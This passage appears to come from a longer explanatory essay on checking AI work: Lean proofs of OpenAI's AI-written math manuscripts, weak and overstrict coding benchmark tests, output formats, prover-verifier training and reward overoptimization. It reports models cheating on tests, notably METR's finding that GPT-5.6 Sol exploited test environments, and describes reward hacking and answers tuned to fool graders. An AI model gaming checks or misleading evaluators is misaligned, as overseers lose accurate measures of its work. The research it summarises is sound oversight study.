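### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. No group of referees could read so many papers quickly, so the release was a good test of how much of their work machine checking can take over.

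About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematics manuscripts had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It had been more careful with the ten results in August, saying in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

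OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits experts.

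A proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors, which a tired reader can miss. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to emerge.

Mathematicians also complained about things that Lean doesn't check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that the papers he looked at cited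 other people's work better.

Bad writing matters for judging whether a result is true only when there is no formal proof. If a proof checker has accepted a proof of the right statement, the theorem holds even if the manuscript is unreadable. Without a formal proof, an evaluator who can't read the manuscript has only the model's reputation to rely on.

A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known results, has made the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work easier by removing some technical difficulties. But nearly two months after its release, the proof was still unchecked, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. A verdict alone can show only that a result is true, and Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said in the same article that mathematicians also need to know why.

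OpenAI has since used both kinds of checking together. In late October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems, and published a Lean proof. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis will verify and explain the work. Those two are well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis they proposed in 1999.

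### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from theorems to the behaviour of AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a harmful outcome is below some limit.

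Dalrymple and colleagues compare advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. Above some level of risk or capability, they argue, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than leaving evaluators to find the danger. This would leave much less room for persuasion, because a fluent safety report wouldn't count as evidence. They present a research agenda and argue only that such safety guarantees could plausibly become feasible and competitive.

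Most questions people ask an AI have no agreed specification. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a summary fair or a medical recommendation considerate that everyone would accept. If a developer writes one anyway, the model may find an output that satisfies it without doing what the developer intended. If the model drafts the specification, a person has to judge whether it is the right one, probably with the model's explanation in front of them, so the model could still persuade them to accept a bad one.

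Supporters can reply that many dangerous systems do have agreed limits. Engineers had settled on 160 megapascals for the hoist's steel beam long before an AI was involved. A specification can also be limited to forbidding particular disasters, such as a chemical plant's controller opening two valves at once, and leave the quality of the controller's other decisions to ordinary evaluation.

This reply works best where doing nothing is safe. A controller that never opens either valve meets the specification, just as the empty list did, and the plant merely stops working. But if one of the valves supplies cooling water, keeping it closed causes the accident. Engineers then have to specify when the valve must open, which requires them to agree on much more about how the plant should run.

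People can also examine a specification before any model has produced an answer. Many experts can spend months on a one-page specification, try to write absurd programs that satisfy it, and publish the problems they find. No evaluator can give that much attention to each of a million answers. However, an error in the specification affects every system that relies on it, whereas a persuasive answer may fool only one evaluator.

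Even if people agreed on the specification, they would still have to judge the world model. A proof that the beam's stress stays below 160 megapascals might assume that the hoist puts a steady 20 kilonewtons on the beam's midpoint. If the load swings or the steel has rusted, the beam may fail even though the proof is valid. Engineers therefore add safety margins and inspect the beam. A developer could have an AI system hand over to a simpler controller when sensor readings no longer match the model, but someone still has to decide how large a mismatch is acceptable, and the kernel can't check that decision.

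## Can code and tests replace a written report of success?

To check whether software works, an evaluator can often run it on examples instead of reading a proof or the model's account of what it did. A test is a short piece of code that gives a program an input and compares the output with an expected answer. Confident comments in the code or a claim that everything works don't affect that comparison. But a test covers only the cases someone thought of, and the expected answer may be wrong.

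SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding, shows the usual arrangement. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and the old code, then writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should keep passing, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

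The text that accompanies a patch can influence the people who review it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 18,256 patches whose descriptions came from the AI tool Copilot. Developers accepted these patches more often and reviewed them faster. The paper also cites Tsay and colleagues, who found in 2014 that a contributor's ties to a project raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. Neither result proves that reviewers accepted worse code, since a clear description may save them time. But according to *CodeReviewBench* (2026), more than half of the patches that bots review get no human attention afterward.

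### A leap-year program that passes its tests

Suppose a developer asks for a program that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The model submits a program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4.

| Year | Right answer | Program's answer | Did the developer test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | Yes |
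| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes | No |

The leap-year program passes all three tests, and the model could truthfully report that the tests include a century year. But the program is wrong for three years in every 400, so testing 100 randomly chosen years would expose the error only about 53% of the time. A developer who remembers the full rule could expose it with one test, the year 1900.

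Real tests have similar gaps. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which a program must pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they failed to convert other kinds of password. Wen and colleagues' programming task left even more room for this kind of error, because passing the two easiest tests earned the reward.

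### How often do tests accept bad work or reject good work?

Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches from 30 leading AI systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

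The new tests had faults too. For 53 of the 500 tasks, they required details of the reference solution that a correct patch didn't need, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, which is still 15.2% of the patches that had officially succeeded.

OpenAI looked mainly at the opposite error, tests that reject correct work. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

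- 35.5% had tests that insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function with a specific name that the task never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task description left out.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

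OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it reports its own models' scores on this benchmark, and the audit could have missed flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

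The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The results suggest that the problem is more widespread.

Models can exploit tests that are too weak or too strict. A wrong program can get full marks on a weak test, and a poor program that happens to use the function name an overly strict test expects can score above a good program that doesn't. A model can remember that name from training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions, and that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training.

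### What maintainers would accept

Even correct code may be unusable if it is hard to read or ignores a project's conventions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches written by five models released between 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four weren't told who had written the patches.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

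After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

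This study improves on an earlier one in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks. It still doesn't fully measure the models' abilities, because the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated tools, and newer models might do better.

METR found little evidence of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. OpenAI's much higher figure came from tasks chosen for their difficulty, which are more likely to have bad tests. METR's sample was small and wasn't random either.

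The choice of evaluator also changes a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time.

### One model, three scores

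In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of software tasks. METR detected cheating, which it defined as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
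|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The interval in the middle row is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks.

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. The scores don't show which estimate to use, because they don't record how the model obtained each pass, so someone has to examine the attempts or build software that does. A developer who rewards every pass during training is in effect using the bottom row, and would reinforce the cheating. Even the standard method counts cheating as success if METR failed to detect it.

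### Better tests and a few careful readers

Hiding the tests stops a model from writing a program to fit them, but only while they stay hidden. Public benchmarks lose this protection when their tasks and solutions enter training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately.

Developers can also generate more tests. Yu and colleagues had a model write tests for the code that each patch affected, and these caught at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Targeting untested lines raised that to 198 tasks. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them, which raised the total to 251. An earlier method caught bad patches in only 10 tasks. However, the new method needs a correct reference solution, which a developer asking for new software doesn't have.

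A model that takes a test's expected answer from the program's output may copy the program's mistake into the test. For example, when testing a leap-year program, a model might choose 1900, which was not a leap year, see that the program calls it one, and record "yes" as the expected answer. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examined tests that models had written for 6,066 faulty AI-written programs. The tests triggered roughly a third of the faults, causing wrong outputs, but detected only 1% to 2% of them.

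Hamidi and colleagues hid the program from the model and had it work out the expected answers from the task description. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The low rates don't apply to AI-written code in general, because the researchers selected faults that were hard to catch. Most of the faults they originally collected were easy to find.

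*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found a more favourable result on 29 real bugs in Python programs. Tests written by a model with relevant context caught 69% of the bugs, while existing human tests caught 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the model, because it wrote its tests for a developer fixing a bug, while people had written theirs for general use.

Property-based testing uses software to generate many inputs and checks the program against a rule that must hold for all of them, instead of against individual expected answers. For example, any 400 consecutive years must contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty program finds 100, so it fails. The rule doesn't catch every error, however, because a program that treated 1900 as a leap year and 2000 as an ordinary year would still find 97.

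In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an AI system took most of its rules from software documentation, and maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs it found across ten programs. In compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable software, it found 4 crashes, while an established tool that generates unusual inputs found 23 different ones. Some documented rules were hard to test because they concern behaviour that doesn't show up in the output. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, recommend combining such rules with ordinary examples.

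Some of what maintainers look for can also be tested. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements from their reviews into separate tests for 303 tasks. Where a requirement is hard to test, a written checklist may help. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), AI-written checklists flagged some patches that had passed their tests, and GPT-5 rated 54% of those flags useful. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition claims that its benchmark, for which maintainers define what they would merge, has an 81% lower rate of false passes than SWE-bench Pro. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, and each task took about 40 hours of work.

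People can also inspect a random sample of the programs that pass. If 20% of passing programs are wrong, a careful review of 50 should find about ten wrong programs and put the error rate at roughly 9% to 31%. The developer would learn that the tests are weak, but the errors in the uninspected programs would remain.

Inspecting a sample of passes can discourage cheating in training only if the penalty is large. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and reviewers inspect 5% of passes and always recognise cheating. A cheating program then earns 0.95 − 0.05L on average, where L is the penalty for being caught, so failing honestly scores higher only if L is more than 19. The penalty would need to be larger if reviewers missed some cheating. Reviewers should examine the program before they read the model's description of it.

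### When a person still has to read the explanation

Tests are most useful when people agree on what a program should do and can tell from its output whether it did. Examples include converting files between formats, calculating a tax bill under fixed rules and fixing a bug that anyone can reproduce. In such cases, a developer can ignore the model's report of success if the tests are varied, kept hidden and written by someone other than the model.

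Changes that aren't meant to alter a program's behaviour are harder to judge this way. Developers often reorganise code to make it easier to understand, but tests can show only that it still works. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers compared human and AI changes that had passed automated checks and rated how willing they were to accept each without further explanation. For reorganised code, 146 rated the AI change lower and 21 rated it higher. Reviewers were reluctant to skip the explanation even for human changes.

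Reviewers can learn from a written explanation why the author chose one design over another, or which problems the author knowingly left unsolved. They can check parts of the explanation against the code, but whether the design suits the project's future needs is a matter of judgement, and a persuasive explanation can still mislead them about that.

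## What do short answers and fixed formats cost?

Restricting what a model writes, for instance by leaving out its explanation of a patch, can make the model reason worse, teach the reader less, and give the reader less to check. Researchers have mostly measured the first effect. It occurs mainly when models must reason inside a template, and it largely disappears if they can reason freely beforehand, but then the model writes a lot that the evaluator never sees.

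### How software keeps a model inside a template

Constrained decoding software first turns the template into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state determines what may come next. The software then repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary.
2. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
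3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the answer and moves to the next state.

Suppose a template for the earlier beam question permits only "safe" or "unsafe", and the right answer is "unsafe". Without the template, the model would begin a calculation 60% of the time, write "unsafe" 25% of the time and "safe" 15%. The software blocks the calculation, so Z is 0.4 and the probability of "unsafe" rises to 62.5% (0.25 / 0.4). But if the model is right 95% of the time after calculating, it would have been right 82% of the time without the template (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.25).

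*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking alone can't cause this loss. If the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay fixed, masking changes the probability of the right answer from P to P/Z\*, where Z\* is the product of the Z values along that answer. Since Z\* is at most 1, the probability can't fall. In the beam example, the probability fell overall because the template also removed the reasoning. The proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the gain comes from making right answers readable to software. A human evaluator might have understood those answers without the masking.

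Masking checks only the next token, so it can make a model give an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give. Suppose the allowed answers are "safe", "unsafe" and "not tested", and half the time the model starts to write "not safe". The software permits "not" but then blocks "safe", so the answer becomes "not tested". Developers can avoid this by choosing answers that don't begin the same way as a forbidden one.

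### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the drawbacks of templates. It compared free text with formats such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. Its template had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, fixed fields |
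|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses probably had little to do with reasoning. Software failed to read 60% of Claude's JSON answers and 23% of Llama's. On a different task, joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave an answer before working it out. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Gemini, for instance, was much better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses with JSON mode.

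Will Kurt works at .txt, a company that develops software for structured output, so he has an interest in the result. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blamed the prompts. One of them told the model that it must "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He wrote new prompts and tested Llama-3-8B again:

| Task | Free text | Template |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77% | 78% |
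| Joining last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt also rescored one set of free-text answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded. A strict search for the phrase "answer is" gave 35% accuracy, the language model they had used to extract answers gave 57%, and a more flexible search gave 61%. The choice of scoring method changed measured accuracy as much as most of the reported format effects did.

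His rebuttal covers only one model. *Let Me Speak Freely?* also includes a test of GPT-4o mini with a newer system that guarantees the requested fields. That system scored 91.7% on school maths, compared with 94.6% for free text and 87.0% for the looser JSON mode. It scored higher than both on the last-letter task, so stricter enforcement evidently did not cause most of the drop in accuracy.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

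Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking tokens. They tested ten models with four formats on maths, science and logic questions. In the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6.

Three of the four closed models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average from the request. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. All four are small or fast versions of their developers' models, so the results provide little direct evidence about the largest ones. Although GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average, its maths score fell by 59 points when software forced it to write in XML, another format with labelled fields. It had started to fill the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve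 by algebraic constraints."

Asking for a format also tended to shorten the model's answers. In about 110,000 paired answers, 71% of the formatted ones were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often (more than 40% of the time) when the length changed most, in either direction. Lee and colleagues didn't vary length separately, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tight length cap could also lower accuracy.

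Nguyen and colleagues also found evidence that masking isn't the main problem. In their tests of eleven open models, masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most reliable gains, up to 17.4%, came from also blocking answers that couldn't be right, such as a word where the question asks for a number. A closed answer list works similarly.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

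A language model can use the text it has already written as working memory. If q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning that comes before it, then:

P(A | q) = Σ P(A | R, q) · P(R | q), summed over all possible R

A template changes P(R | q), the probability of each line of reasoning, if it applies from the first token, but not if it applies only after the reasoning. Lee and colleagues also cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers. Requiring a model to choose from a closed list without reasoning first therefore limits what it can work out, as well as what it can say.

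Developers can make room for reasoning in three ways. They can let the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass, use a model that writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, or turn on the masking only when the model produces a particular token. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested the third method.

The table compares the options on maths problems. "Template only" means that the model had to put its reasoning inside the template.

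| Model and source | Free text | Free reasoning, then template | Template only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school maths, Tam and colleagues | 75.1% | Slightly lower than free text | 48.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths, Kurt | 77% | Not tested | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths, *Thinking Before Constraining* | 66.2% | 77.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths, Lee and colleagues | 84.0% | About 83% | About 76% |

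The 66.2% understates free-text accuracy because it counts only answers that followed a set phrase. The second 48.9% matches Tam and colleagues' figure and probably comes from their work. The last row is the best guide because it averages over four formats and several prompts, and a language model judged whether each answer was mathematically right. Out of 1,000 problems, Qwen3-8B would get about 160 wrong in free text, 170 with free reasoning followed by a template, and 240 with only the template. No row covers a verdict without reasoning, which would presumably do worse.

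Very small models gain more from writing a free draft first. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that this raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 15.2% to 39.0% on school maths, and that of a model with 1.5 billion from 49.4% to 73.9%. An answer counted only if it was both right and correctly formatted. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) says the worrying failure in small models is a wrong answer in a valid format, which a format check will accept.

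Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of open model, task and format. A second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and worsened it in 2, while hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens, which may make it too slow or expensive for some uses.

### What hidden reasoning does to a limit on the answer

A model can reason at length in hidden text without increasing the number of messages it can send to the evaluator. The earlier template still allows only 440 messages, even if the model writes 5,000 tokens before choosing one. If people have checked all 440, the extra reasoning can't produce a message they haven't seen.

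A word limit offers less protection. A vast number of 55-word answers are possible, and a model that reasons at length can compare many of them before choosing the one most likely to win approval. Christiano's measure of complexity reflects how hard a source has searched for its messages, so a short answer chosen this way could score as more complex than a longer one written without reflection. This is an inference from how the measure works, and these experiments did not test it on people.

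Training can also shape reasoning that no evaluator reads. If developers reward everything the model wrote before a highly rated answer, they also reinforce its hidden reasoning, including any guesses about what the evaluator wants to hear.

Showing the reasoning to evaluators would bring back the free text that the restriction was meant to remove, and it might not help them much. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that long-winded reasoning makes oversight harder for weaker models and tires human readers more. Developers could instead give the reasoning to separate auditors whose opinions don't affect the rating. The model could still mislead the auditors, but it wouldn't be rewarded for doing so.

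### Caveats that have no field

Even a model that reasons perfectly can't report a doubt if the format has no place for it. *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a post by the software company BoundaryML, describes a program that asks a model to extract data from a receipt. If someone submits a picture of an elephant, the model should be able to say it isn't a receipt, but the template only has fields for a receipt's contents. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the template permits the right answer.

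Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy much more often than the loss of caveats. The earlier training runs with a length penalty give some indirect evidence of lost caveats, since they made the model more confident as well as briefer. Readers in the capped-length persuasion experiment also felt they had learned less.

Leaving out a caveat can make a model's verdicts more expensive to use. Suppose half of the verdicts have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 60% chance. Checking a verdict costs $1 and always exposes an error, while an unnoticed error costs $10. If an engineer sees only the verdicts, the average error rate is 22.5%, so accepting one unchecked costs $2.25 on average, and it is cheaper to check them all. If a second field marks the more reliable half "confident" and the rest "unsure", the engineer can accept the confident verdicts at an average cost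 of $0.50 each and check the others at $1 each, which lowers the overall average from $1 to $0.75.

A one-bit confidence field avoids a quarter of the loss caused by the restricted format, provided that the model reports its confidence honestly. A "cannot tell" option and a field for flagging a false premise also add little to the output's length. Unanticipated caveats are harder to keep because they need free text.

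A format can also make prose worse. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, a judge model rated the writing 5 to 16 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the LaTeX code before judging made little difference, so the wording itself was worse. All five models recovered part of the loss when they wrote freely first and the text was converted to LaTeX afterwards.

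### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

A model's solutions can become hard to check even without any limit on format. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths and rewarded it only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

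*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., OpenAI, 2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from more heavily trained models as when judging solutions from less heavily trained ones. The study had 75 participants, who were given 45 seconds to judge each solution.

To make solutions easier to check, the researchers set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much weaker verifier, which estimates whether they are right. The goal has two parts. Under completeness, the prover gives right solutions and the verifier accepts them. Under soundness, the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Training alternates between the two models:

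1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. The helpful prover earns more for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns more for wrong ones that do.
4. The sneaky prover's successful tricks go into the verifier's next set of examples.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The reward is −1 if the solution scores no better than average. For a solution that scores above average, the helpful prover gets V′ if the answer is right and −V′ if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the opposite.

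The final helpful prover was about as easy for people to check as the original model, but it achieved only half of the accuracy gain that came from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which implies that the original model's accuracy was around 40%.

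The method depends on a suitable gap between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The method also requires known answers and a subject in which people can explain their reasons, which excludes skills like a translator's unexplained feel for French.

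The training also produces a model that can write convincing wrong solutions on request. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. The pilot had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or learning may have affected the result. It also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, much as in ordinary preference training. That prover's solutions didn't become significantly easier for people to judge.

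Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. They worried that pressure to make the reasoning itself readable could lower accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee later tried this two-model approach with much smaller models and no human judges.

| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
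| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Trained in the original kind of game | 22.3% |
| Trained for right answers, with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, although no rule required this. The translator kept the first model's answer 99.8% of the time, including when it was wrong, so about 43% of its solutions supported a wrong answer. Without a human test, it isn't clear how many of these wrong answers people would have caught.

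Kim and Lee also point out that their prover in the original kind of game had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may be another main reason for its low score. If so, part of the drop in score that seemed to come from making answers checkable came from the lack of prior reasoning.

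## Do limits on content become something the model learns to game?

A model can't gain reward by breaking a rule if software blocks every answer that breaks it, as a grammar or a closed list of answers does. But the software doesn't check whether an answer is true, and it enforces the rule even if the rule is badly specified. Training can still favour whichever permitted answer evaluators overrate most.

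Nobody can write a formal grammar that rules out persuasive language. A developer who wants to forbid it has to have a person or a model grade each answer for persuasive language. That grade then becomes part of what training maximises, so the model can learn to game it. Prompting the model to avoid persuasive language doesn't enforce the limit, since models follow even requested word counts only loosely.

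Suppose a misleading passage raises an answer's rating by 0.5 points, but a grader catches such passages 80% of the time and deducts 1 point for each. The passage lowers the answer's score by 0.3 points on average, so training discourages it. A subtler version might raise the rating by only 0.4 points but be caught only 30% of the time. It raises the score by 0.1 points on average, so training encourages it, and the grader finds fewer violations than before.

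### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in preference training. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. It then trained smaller proxy reward models to predict the gold model's preferences from up to 90,000 comparisons, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first but later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

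They described the gold score, R, with two formulas. One is for picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of n answers

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation erodes them.

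With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives its highest gold score, 1.0, at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy would not produce such a fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, true quality still rises with the proxy score on average, but by a smaller amount.

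Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments gave no explicit law for the effect of data. The experiments also leave out persuasion, because the gold score counted as the truth and nothing represented an evaluator misled by an answer. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that are.

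*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### When the rule is part of a checklist

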